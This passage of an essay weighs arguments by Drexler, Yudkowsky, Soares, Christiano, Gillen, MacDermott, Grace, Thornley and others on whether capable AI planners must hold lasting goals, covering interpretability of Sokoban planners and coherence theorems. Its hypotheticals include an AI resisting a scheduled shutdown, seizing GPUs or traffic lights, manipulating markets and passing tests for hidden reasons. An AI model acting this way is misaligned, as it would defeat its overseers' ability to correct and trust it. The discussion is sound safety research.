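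This argument is about waste, so it may not rule out an unwanted aim that takes very few resources to pursue. In section 9.4, Drexler writes that a trained system might perform unknown tasks, but not tasks that both take substantial resources and are irrelevant to what the developers select for. A design component with a slight bias towards bridges that need more sensors would use almost no resources on the bias. A component that worked for a hidden aim only in rare situations that never came up in training would lose no score. The library and the upgrades also carry information from one project to the next, so a bias could persist even if no component kept any memory of a task after finishing it.

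Developers can inspect a library more easily than the inside of a neural network, which is an advantage of dividing the work. Drexler also sees human oversight as part of good design, because the purpose of the system is to find out what people want and provide it. But he doesn't claim that oversight is enough, and he warns in Section 26.7 that systems can give people what they think they want and still cause enormous problems.

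### Selection and responsive agency

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) turns from the tasks people would assign, as in the design example, to what training puts into a system. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that doesn't survive long enough to reproduce passes nothing on, so self-preservation is a precondition for everything else an animal can do. Machine learning selects parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training methods that reliably produce useful systems, without scoring any system by whether it continues to exist.

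Drexler concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply intelligence to a task when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. He compares them to domestic animals such as cattle, which breeders selected for docility and milk, making them less fit for life in the wild.

Drexler's essay adds a condition to his earlier point about instrumental subgoals. Bostrom's argument applies to systems that act on final goals, but Drexler says many people extend it to any sufficiently intelligent system, including one that only reasons about goals. In the clinic case, only the dispatcher could act on the subgoal of controlling the road.

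Drexler's account of selection is persuasive about survival as a basic drive, but less so about persistence within a task, which training can reward, as Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize. Drexler replies in a note that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play often, or at all. This is a good reason to doubt that winning produces a lasting preference for more games, but it doesn't show how far the system would go to win a game already in progress.

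Drexler accepts that AI systems can acquire goals in other ways. Language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and they can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them to. Goals could also come from reinforcement learning (training by reward) in an environment, from designs that keep a goal active, or from companies that use AI to maximize profit. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions that developers and governments could change, whereas a foundational drive would be inherent in the system and harder to counter. He bases this distinction on how training works and reports no experiments on how easily developers can remove learned goals.

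In January 2026, Drexler substantially revised the essay and retitled it *The Resource Frame*. The argument about selection is nearly the same, but he now contrasts a "creature frame", in which AI is a being with drives, with a "resource frame", in which it is a pool of abilities that people can organize. In a new section on what he does and doesn't claim, he says that AI systems can and do show goal-directed behaviour, and that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions hold. He had already accepted in the November version that systems can behave in goal-directed ways, even towards survival, so the revision withdraws little except the impression left by the old title.

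In the new section, Drexler also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof. They must show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only to show that some architectures stay bounded and steerable. This is right if the question is whether search logically implies preferences, since a single counterexample would answer it. For safety, developers also have to find such an architecture and choose to use it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, is less optimistic about the prospects and argues that agency is central to the development of intelligence in both natural and artificial systems.

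Drexler had considered a similar possibility in section 7 of his 2019 report, where he called it plausible that general learning ability requires human-like experience of the world. He argued that even if learning this way produced opaque and troublesome agents, developers could use them to help create compact systems that kept the ability to learn without the dangerous goals. This may work, but only if people can control the agents long enough to extract what they need.

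### The exchange with Yudkowsky in 2022

In 2022, Yudkowsky objected to a post in which Drexler argued that people can prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. Yudkowsky said that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all get a better outcome by cooperating, they would find a way to do it. The objection assumes that each system prefers some outcomes in the world to others. Drexler didn't accept this assumption. He described intelligence as a property, like skill at prediction, that many systems can have without being minds. His example was the language model, which learns to predict text and can simulate agents, but doesn't fit easily into a theory in which everything intelligent is an agent.

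Yudkowsky agreed that many kinds of system are possible, but he thought the harder question was which of them developers could produce by training large, inscrutable networks. He could believe that some relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate with one another, but he asked how anyone would use them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later.

Drexler accepted that this was the key question. He answered that the systems Yudkowsky called weak could excel at "time- and resource-bounded tasks" such as engineering design, strategic planning and exercises that pit attackers against defenders. He said people could use them to prepare defences before any hostile system was strong enough to matter. He also denied that his argument about collusion required limited intelligence. By "bounded" he meant limits on the task. Yudkowsky, however, doubted that training would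 produce highly capable components without wider goals. Drexler's list of useful tasks explains why people would want such components, but it doesn't show that training would produce them.

### Risks that Drexler accepts

In section 14 of the 2019 report, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler writes that people could use advanced services to build autonomous, self-modifying agents, which could threaten humanity's existence if nobody directed or constrained them properly. Services could also make malicious people more powerful. Some would be harmful because people liked them, such as more addictive games or messages written to appeal regardless of truth. The 2025 essay treats this last danger, from systems that become very good at pleasing people, as the primary concern.

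Some of the risks involve agency directly. Drexler thinks people may well build systems to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. In section 18.9, he imagines a system trained by reinforcement learning that has internet access and the objective of moving money into certain accounts. This task has no natural end, and every extra resource helps. The system could profit by betting that a share price will fall and then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

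He also concedes, in section 14.8, that services may together behave like an agent even when nobody intended it, and that there is no clear line between agents and non-agents. Suppose the clinic replaces its dispatcher with one program that monitors the truck and another that sends the planner a new request whenever a delivery falls behind. Each program performs a bounded task, but together they will keep steering supplies towards the clinic until somebody switches them off.

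## The case that the goal is an input to the search

Some researchers agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that finding plans for hard goals takes consequentialist reasoning, but agree with Drexler that a system can do this without lasting preferences of its own. In their view, whoever makes the request supplies the goal, and the system drops it when the work is finished. This requires retargetable search, which takes its goal as an input and can be given a different one just as easily.

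In the formula for plan search, the goal enters as the score S. A planner with a lasting preference would have a second term that no request can change:

```
retargetable:         argmax over p of  Σ_o  M(o | p) × S(o)
lasting preference:   argmax over p of  Σ_o  M(o | p) × [ S(o) + k × L(o) ]
```

S(o) comes from the request. L(o) is how strongly the planner itself favours outcome o, and k is the weight it gives to L(o). Both planners predict consequences and keep the plan with the highest score, so knowing that a system searches over consequences isn't enough to determine whether k is zero.

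### Asking for something else

Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that success at long tasks and wanting things go together. Commenting on it in 2023, Paul Christiano said it was unclear whether a system that can tell people which action would maximize X also wants X. He suggested asking the same system which action would maximize Y. It might still pursue X, or it might just be good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes.

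Suppose the clinic's planner has a lasting preference for keeping the roads to the clinic open, and a parade organizer asks it for the route most likely to finish before the rain. The high street has a 0.90 chance of this but blocks the way to the clinic. The river road has a 0.85 chance and leaves it clear. Let L be 1 if the way stays clear and 0 if it doesn't. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

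| Weight of the lasting preference | High street | River road | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | High street |
| k = 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.89 | High street |
| k = 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | River road |

An organizer can detect only the last planner's preference, and only with some other way of knowing that the high street was the better choice. A weak preference doesn't affect the recommendation unless two plans are nearly tied. Even a strong preference won't show up in responses to requests that have nothing to do with roads. Christiano's test is therefore better at exposing a strong preference that people already suspect than at ruling out every preference they haven't thought of.

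Christiano also objected to how Soares used the word "want". Soares meant only that a system returns to a target despite obstacles, and Christiano replied that language models already do this. If someone prompts a model to achieve X and connects it to tools, it will suggest ways around obstacles and often succeed. But the user can change the model's goal by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He saw "a sleight of hand" in establishing that AIs want things in Soares's sense and then drawing conclusions that require wants people can't control or test.

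Christiano didn't predict that future systems would stay this easy to redirect. He thought a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably went along with reward during training. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent, but saw no special connection with long tasks. So he also expects that training may produce lasting preferences, but he denies that they follow from the ability to plan.

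### Wanting what one is told to want

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and safety researcher, answered that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want things. Soares had claimed only that doing long tasks goes with wanting things, not that the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo proposed settling that claim before discussing whether people will be able to see and control what highly capable systems want. Much of his hope for a technical solution rested on keeping an AI's chain of thought faithful, meaning that the reasoning it writes out before acting is the reasoning that guides it.

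Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree mostly about a word here. One participant suggested replacing Soares's argument with the plainer message that language-model agents already want things and are becoming more common and more competent, and that it would be increasingly frightening if they wanted something at odds with what people want. Kokotajlo said he was already telling people almost exactly this.

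A more substantial disagreement was about who supplies the goal. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that in the language-model agents of 2023, people wrote the prompts and the surrounding program by hand, understood why these worked, and could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. He compared such an agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps giving him new tasks and is the only one who cares about the long-term result. He thought companies often achieve long-run goals this way. Someone objected that a company's employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses.

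Greenblatt added that people would lose this advantage if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating humans or from human-designed programs. Another participant expected this to happen because training an agent this way would offer a tempting amount of power. Developers have since moved in this direction. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, acquired its reasoning abilities mainly through reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's example still shows that a system can pursue long-term goals even if none of its components has them, but it is a less accurate description of the systems people now build.

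Two other replies in the thread raise problems that changing the prompt does not solve. One participant observed that people can devise a plan to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, since they may only want to answer a question. The reply was that people usually answer questions because doing so serves other goals. Similarly, an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals, and answering questions is unlikely to be the main one. If so, the planner might serve X on Monday and Y on Tuesday in pursuit of some Z that nobody asked about, and pass Christiano's test both times.

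The other reply treated a language model as something that can simulate many different agents. Asking about Y may produce a different simulated agent from asking about X. This doesn't make the agent for X any safer while it is running. That agent could have strong aims throughout a long task even if the underlying model has none.

### A planner inside a loop

Several participants separated the model from the larger system that uses it. One of them compared the model to a calculator. It turns inputs into outputs, and nothing outside the calculation affects the result. People can put a calculator inside a machine that does pursue some state of the world, and the calculator remains what it was. The same commenter called a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions:

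- Nobody can usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world.
- If someone samples its behaviour at random, there is a negligible chance of getting a strong optimizer that resists correction.

The word "unconditional" allows for a model that pursues a goal when prompted to. The commenter thought most language models trained only to predict varied text came close to meeting both conditions, but that systems trained by reinforcement learning on rare, distant rewards did not.

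A goal-agnostic model can still be part of a system that steers, as the clinic's planner is when other programs keep sending it new requests. One participant, trying to state the opposing case fairly, described how this could escalate. Harder problems bring more obstacles, and people make the system more efficient by letting it remove more of them itself. Eventually, they might have dangerous optimization without ever having trained a network with goals about the world. The participant personally expected strong forces against this outcome and many chances to avoid it.

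If such a loop keeps its goal in a text file, people can read and edit the goal. But the planner will favor plans that stop them from editing it if those plans score higher. Suppose the file contains "keep the clinic supplied" and, according to the latest report, an operator intends to stop the program at noon. A planner that scores plans by their outcomes will rank plans that prevent the shutdown above plans that don't, if it has considered any that do and predicts that the shutdown would disrupt deliveries. The request and the world model are enough to produce this ranking, without any wish to survive.

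### Predictions about long tasks

One participant asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others, and offered some in return. The first was that AI would be able to write novels that blinded human raters, or comparably reliable models, would pick at least half the time over a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The participant gave this a 70% chance of happening by 1 December 2025 and, if it did, an 85% chance that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. The participant's general claim was that AIs can handle long tasks without goals that carry over from one situation to another, and that most of their agency will come from programs that prompt them to plan, criticize, act and review.

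Only the 85% prediction bears on preferences, and it's the harder one to score. Another commenter argued that most of the disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that defining it precisely enough would take many more scientific insights. The first participant thought a rough method would do, such as asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. That would settle a bet but not necessarily the question, because the researchers would be judging outward behaviour, and a retargetable planner can behave identically to one with a small k.

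Others named tasks they expected to require wanting. One predicted that an AI won't reliably trade on its own behalf, rather than for a person or company, until it wants things. This is probably true, but only because trading on one's own behalf already involves wanting something. Another quoted an older challenge from Soares, which was to train a model only on text from before 1991 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. The test is whether the model proposes the more indirect answers later writers gave, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Success would be evidence of original thought, but it would reveal little about whether the model keeps any goal after it has answered.

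### Habits or a general procedure

The thread left open how a trained system that plans well would work internally. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discussed this in an unfinished dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*. MacDermott distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in all contexts from one that can work towards goals but pursues different ones, or none, depending on the context. He thinks high capability implies the second kind but not the first, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen thinks the second kind is unstable, because a capable system that reflects on itself will tend to lose its dependence on context.

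Their main example is an AI that carries out a six-month machine learning project. Both agree that it must set objectives, break them down, test ideas and revise its plans. They disagree about whether it would also look for ways to take over somebody else's GPUs when it ran short of computing power. MacDermott imagines a machine that does research with the resources people have given it. It might know how to break into a server and still never consider doing so.

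He explains this by separating how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses for planning. A single system could choose chess moves by looking ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. Training on research might teach it a large set of habits that together amount to planning within research. In his account, hacking would not be among the strategies the system puts together, so it would not need a rule to reject it. In terms of plan search, the limit would be in the generator, and the score could stay the same.

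Gillen replies that research trains a system to overcome such limits. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some knowledge, work out where to get it and use it in their next plan. An AI that had practised this in thousands of situations would have a general procedure for it, and a shortage of GPUs is an ordinary research problem. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any truly novel six-month project that differ more from the training data than the steps for obtaining GPUs do. MacDermott concedes that he can't refute this, though both men say that "different" needs a better definition.

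MacDermott's later argument uses three thought experiments about training. In the first, developers train a capable model to output only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". He expects it to learn a simple rule for those prompts, without planning how to produce the word. In the second, they train a model never to use the letter "g" in its written reasoning, and it becomes a little less likely to try techniques such as "graph aggregation". In the third, they reward a model for researching in the style of a particular scientist, and it overlooks some effective strategies that don't fit the style. In the last two cases, something other than a goal influences which plans the model considers.

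Gillen accepted the first case as long as "blah" was a single token, the unit of text a language model handles at one time. He doubted that the restrictions in the other cases would last. After six months of reading other people's work, the AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and practise having them. To last, a restriction would have to keep working even when it prevented the AI from solving its problem. A reader suggested that training might block reflection above a certain level without harming ordinary problem-solving. Gillen thought this possible, but only for developers who deeply understood the system's internals.

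Gillen's argument is strong for AIs that must overcome new obstacles for months, and it makes MacDermott's well-behaved research machine look fragile. But it concerns only the means such an AI would consider. An AI that would seize GPUs to finish one project might still start the next with a different goal and no interest in the last one. Gillen began by claiming that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and he expected reflection to remove the dependence on context. He and MacDermott stopped before properly discussing reflection, so there is still no argument for the step from general means to a fixed goal.

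### Search inside trained networks

Gillen and MacDermott were speculating about future systems, but researchers can already look for search inside smaller networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network was model-free, so its developers gave it no explicit model of how moves change the board. It learned from reward over 250 million moves.

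The team first looked for plans in the network's activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from those activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square and in which direction. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters, too few to compute a solution. They did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

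Bush and colleagues then watched these plans develop. The network extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once, and sometimes abandoned a short route that turned out to be blocked. When the team made it wait five moves before acting, its plans became more accurate during the wait. The network began to solve additional puzzles with this extra time at the same stage of training as the readable plans appeared.

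A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the team also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations at squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained, random probes. There were 200 levels of each type, and the team tried each of the network's three layers:

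| Layer | Player takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied a lot between probes, but the difference is large everywhere except for boxes in the first layer. The internal plans clearly influence what the network does. The team renewed the "never" signal at every move, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would have gone back to the short route if they had stopped.

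*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network. Certain channels in the network's memory store future pushes, and each channel represents one direction. Learned connections extend these pushes into paths, starting from the boxes and from the goal. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it. The network learned this form of backtracking from training for reward alone.

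These findings support the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that selecting a system for results can produce search that nobody wrote. They are less encouraging about retargetability. The network reads the positions of the targets from the board, so those positions are an input, and Bush and colleagues saw it form plans for boards with more boxes and targets than usual. But training fixed the kind of goal. No request can make this network push its boxes into a corner, and the interventions changed only the route it took to solve the puzzle. A network can therefore learn to search without giving users a way to enter a different kind of goal.

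Language models are better candidates, since developers train them on many kinds of requests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a language-model agent that moves through a two-dimensional grid towards a goal. Probes of its activations recovered multi-step plans and a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the map and plans. After it had reasoned, its activations held less information about the map and more about the next action. This fits the idea that the model reads the goal from the task and represents it for that task. To show that the encoded goal guides the search, though, researchers would have to change it inside the network and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

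In planners with an explicit world model, people can change the target without changing the model. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) kept the world model and the planner the same but replaced the final goal with a nearby target from recorded experience. The planner then reached goals that it otherwise missed, and extra search towards the final goal did not produce the same gains. The paper also proves that a planner that scores plans by distance to the goal can get stuck even when its predictions are perfect. For example, suppose a truck must first drive away from a clinic to reach the only bridge. A planner that looks a few streets ahead and counts only the distance to the clinic will keep the truck where it is.

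The nearby targets in these experiments were steps towards the same final goal, so the experiments didn't test whether the planner would serve an opposed goal equally well. They do show that whatever chooses the targets can do part of the planning. Anyone who wants to know what outcome such a system is working towards therefore has to examine how it chooses targets, as well as the planner.

### A planner that serves any goal

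If a planner serves X and Y equally well, even on test requests where a suspected preference would have changed the answer, its testers have good reason to think the preference is weak or absent. Such a planner refutes the claim that good planning must come with a lasting preference. It is much weaker evidence about systems nobody has built yet, because training may add preferences to a search that would work without them, as Christiano expects. A system that understood it was being tested could also serve Y for its own reasons.

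Retargetability also doesn't limit what the planner will recommend for its current goal. The clinic's planner would recommend closing the road even if its goal were erased a second later. Being able to change the goal helps only if someone notices what is wrong with the plan.

A perfectly retargetable planner will work as hard to get a road closed for a robbery as for a delivery. Developers can restrict who uses it or put a separate filter in front of it. They can also train the planner to refuse harmful requests, but a planner that reliably refuses because of the harm it predicts has something like the term k × L(o), a ranking of outcomes that its users cannot change. The developers would then have chosen to give it a lasting preference, and they would need some way to check that it was the one they intended.

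## Whether coherence theorems supply the preferences

Decision theory seems to let us infer preferences from competence. The argument is that a system whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes throw away something it values, and that a very capable system would notice this and stop, so it must act as if it maximized expected utility. People who find this alarming add that such a system will pursue the outcomes it prefers most and gather resources to secure them. They call the results behind the argument coherence theorems.

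### The axioms and the money pump

The best-known result is from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
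- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% leads to the same thing either way.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that:

```
agent prefers A to B   ⇔   Σ_o A(o) × u(o)  >  Σ_o B(o) × u(o)
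```

Here A(o) is the probability of outcome o under lottery A.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a system prefers a truck to a motorbike, a van to a truck and a motorbike to a van, and will pay 1 for each swap it likes. It starts with the motorbike and pays to swap it for the truck, then the truck for the van, then the van for the motorbike. It now has what it started with, is 3 poorer, and would lose another 3 each time the cycle repeated.

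No utility function that depends only on the vehicle and the money left could produce these choices. Each swap would have to raise the utility of the vehicle by enough to cover the fee, but the three changes add up to zero over a full cycle, so they can't all be positive.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018, Shah replied that the theorem excludes much less than people assume. A utility function may depend on the whole history of the world, including the system's own actions. Let h* be the history that the system actually produces. Then the system maximizes this function:

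```
U(h) = 1 if h = h*,  and 0 otherwise
```

By this standard, a robot twitching on the floor and the system that keeps buying back its own motorbike are both perfect maximizers.

In a world with chance events, the same rule for choosing actions could lead to many histories, so the function has to reward the system for following its rule. Suppose the rule requires the system to switch itself off at the first step, and the function gives a reward of 1 for every action that follows the rule. A maximizer would get more reward by breaking the rule once, staying on and collecting 1 at each of the next hundred steps. The function must therefore give no reward after the first departure from the rule.

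Shah's twitching robot illustrates that any possible behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility, so that description can't by itself imply that a system is dangerous. He also considered a world without chance, in which an AI could predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But in that world the theorem requires little more than a consistent order of preference, which is hardly enough to make a system dangerous.

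In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez replied that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. One possible connection is description length. The function U contains the system's entire history, so it takes as long to write down as the behaviour it is meant to explain. By contrast, if a system gets supplies to a clinic past a thousand different obstacles, "get the supplies there" and a map will predict most of what it does. That would be good evidence of steering, but it comes from watching the system, not from the theorem.

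### Preferences about future states

The money pump depends on a distinction that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. Someone with a preference about future states judges a course of action by the state of the world after it ends, and usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes uses Yudkowsky's 2017 example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another. The customer is defeating himself if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but he may simply be paying a little to enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

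If we assume that a system cares only about how things end up, some behaviour is clearly incoherent. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* argues that coherence is a nontrivial requirement in at least one simple kind of environment. For example, suppose a score depends only on where a truck is at noon and how much fuel it has left, with more fuel being better. Driving from the clinic to the school and back can't be the best plan, because staying parked would leave the truck in the same place with more fuel.

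The same assumption affects whether most goals give a system a reason to keep running. Suppose a controller's first command either leaves a robot's motor on or turns it off for good, and its next two commands each name one of three rooms. With the motor on, the robot goes to the rooms named. With the motor off, it stays where it is, though the controller still sends the commands. If we rank the possibilities at random, how often does the top one require the motor to stay on?

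| What the ranking covers | Possibilities with motor on | Possibilities with motor off | Chance that the top one needs the motor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot ends up | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| The sequence of places it visits | 9 | 1 | 9/10 |
| The sequence of commands | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |

A randomly chosen ranking of final states tends to favour staying on, and a ranking of everything that happens to the robot tends to favour it even more. A commenter on Byrnes's post cited a finding of this kind by Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher. A ranking of commands doesn't have this tendency. All three rankings satisfy the axioms, so the difference comes entirely from what they rank. Real training doesn't choose rankings at random, and the table doesn't show which kind it would produce.

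Some of Shah's readers suggested considering only utility functions over world states. Shah replied that he wanted to know why an AI would have such preferences. He thought there were reasons to expect them, such as people wanting to build goal-directed systems, but these are not theorems. In a later comment, Yudkowsky argued that the objection missed the point. If a system is trained on later outcomes, training will penalize going in circles, and a strange preference for circular trades won't survive. Another participant agreed that this is a legitimate reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes, but said it is a separate premise that Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume without argument. That seems right, because Yudkowsky's reply is a prediction about how developers will train AI and what the training will select. The prediction may well be correct, but the axioms don't imply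 it.

If "outcome" means the state of the world when the plan ends, an outcome-scored planner has the kind of score Byrnes worries about. It would score a plan that seizes control of the city's traffic lights at nine and hands them back at noon the same as an equally reliable plan that never touches them. Byrnes similarly argues that no ranking of distant future states can capture "the humans will remain in control", because an AI could satisfy such a ranking by taking power away from people now and returning it much later.

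Byrnes's remedy is to mix the two kinds of preference. In his simplified example, an AI scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, that there will eventually be many paperclips and that humans will remain in control, and picks a plan that does well on both. He expects that such an AI could still invent things and plan far ahead, as people do with their own mixed preferences. He concedes that it would make fewer paperclips than a rival that cared only about paperclips, and that nobody knows how it would apply an idea like "in control" in very unfamiliar situations. He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI will have some preferences about the distant future, but disputes the claim that it will have no others.

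### Planners that start afresh

Drexler points out in section 6.4 of his 2019 report that some systems can't violate the axioms. A null agent never acts, an indifferent agent values all outcomes equally, and an agent that acts only once never makes a second choice that could conflict with the first. Satisfying the axioms can therefore be trivial for a system of any intelligence. This supports his view that optimizing within a bounded task needn't involve broader aims.

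A planner that acts only once can still make many decisions, however. A plan for evacuating a city may contain thousands, and a planner that scores whole plans will make them fit together. Whoever carries out the plan will then behave much like a maximizer of S, even though the planner produced only one output.

A money pump also needs an agent that keeps trading from the same budget. Suppose a clinic consults a planner on three mornings, and it recommends replacing the motorbike with the truck, then the truck with the van, then the van with the motorbike. Each swap costs 1. The clinic has lost 3, but the planner has no budget and no record of earlier mornings. Each morning it returned the option with the higher score, so it has lost nothing by its own scores.

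The recommendations may not be mistaken. The clinic might have asked for more capacity on Monday, lower fuel costs on Tuesday and the fastest way through traffic on Wednesday. Within one episode, a planner that gives each option a single number can't rank them in a circle. If its advice goes in circles across episodes, either the requests changed or some of the predictions or scores were inconsistent. The clinic, not the planner, would have a reason to correct those inconsistencies.

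### Pressure towards coherence

A weaker argument might still work. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but says what matters is which behaviour becomes more likely. She suggests three ways coherence could increase. An agent might reform its own conflicting preferences, the people or processes that produce agents might make them more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete the others.

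Grace also objects to judging coherence from the outside. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off when the argument ends. Similarly, an observer can invent a utility function that makes a system's behaviour look coherent, but if the system's real preferences conflict, it may still have a reason to change.

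One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes she can't attend. The program might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently with each purchase, it is wasting the user's money by its own standards.

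Grace expects such a system to settle on something close to its original preferences and waste less effort. An agent that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated. Since less wasteful systems pursue their goals more forcefully, she concludes that pressure for coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. She doesn't claim to know how strong that pressure is. Many people remain incoherent in the Allais paradox, where their choices between two pairs of gambles violate the independence axiom.

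In the discussion that followed, Shah said the argument explains how a system that already has weak goals might come to pursue them consistently. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. Grace largely agreed, and guessed that the pressure is absent in systems with no goals at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary Grace wrote soon afterwards, also states that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

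Two participants in a later exchange disagreed about whether competition could make up for a lack of goals. One imagined a class of bored teenagers playing a stock-market game, who don't care about winning and only want the prices to show funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that none of them took. The other replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever traded coherently. The reply is a good account of markets in which traders keep their winnings, but a planner that keeps nothing between episodes can't go bankrupt or grow rich, although its owner can.

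The most plausible pressure on such a planner to be consistent comes from the people who build and use it. Grace notes that if someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and her AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. The clinic's developers might respond by fixing how much money an hour's delay is worth and using that figure in every request. The planner's advice would then follow a stable ranking, which is one part of a lasting preference. But the developers could change the figure whenever they liked, and consistent advice doesn't give the planner a reason to resist. Likewise, tests showing that a language model's choices are coherent wouldn't establish whether it would act to protect them.

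### Gaps in the ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step of the argument in 2023. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he quotes several writers who claim that agents must either act like maximizers of expected utility or follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Thornley argues that no theorem establishes this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result connects four conditions to a utility function but doesn't involve dominated strategies, so a separate argument is needed to show that an agent that breaks a condition will follow one.

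Completeness seems the easiest condition to break safely. For example, an adviser that uses Drexler's Pareto criteria doesn't rank the road closure against the bridge. If a third option is the same bridge with a pointless fee of 1, the adviser prefers the bridge without the fee to the one with it, but ranks neither against the closure. If it accepts any swap that isn't clearly worse, it could swap the bridge without the fee for the closure, then the closure for the bridge with the fee, and end with something worse than it began with. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, and it can still leave the closure and the bridge unranked.

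Caution has costs too, though. Suppose an adviser accepts a change only if neither reliability nor disruption gets worse:

| Change offered | Expected deliveries | Minutes of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.05 | +1 |
| Tuesday | −0.01 | −10 |
| Both together | +0.04 | −9 |

The adviser rejects both changes, though accepting both would have improved reliability and reduced disruption. It would accept both if it had an exchange rate that valued 0.01 of a delivery at anywhere between 0.2 and 10 minutes of disruption. The adviser therefore has an incentive to fill gaps in its ranking, which answers part of Thornley's criticism.

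But the adviser could also consider Monday and Tuesday together, see that rejecting both changes is dominated, and pick any of the other three combinations. An observer could find an exchange rate that fits whichever combination it picked. Accepting only Monday's change, for example, fits any rate above 10 minutes. So in this case, avoiding dominated strategies makes the adviser look like a maximizer. But the adviser never used the rate, and its choice next week might fit a different one.

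Thornley has since proposed using such gaps on purpose, by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, 2025). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. An agent trained this way would prefer making three deliveries before shutting down at noon to making two, but would have no preference between either of these and making six before shutting down in the evening. No utility function can represent these preferences, because six deliveries by evening can't have the same utility as both three by noon and two by noon. Thornley proves that if the agent also meets some other conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

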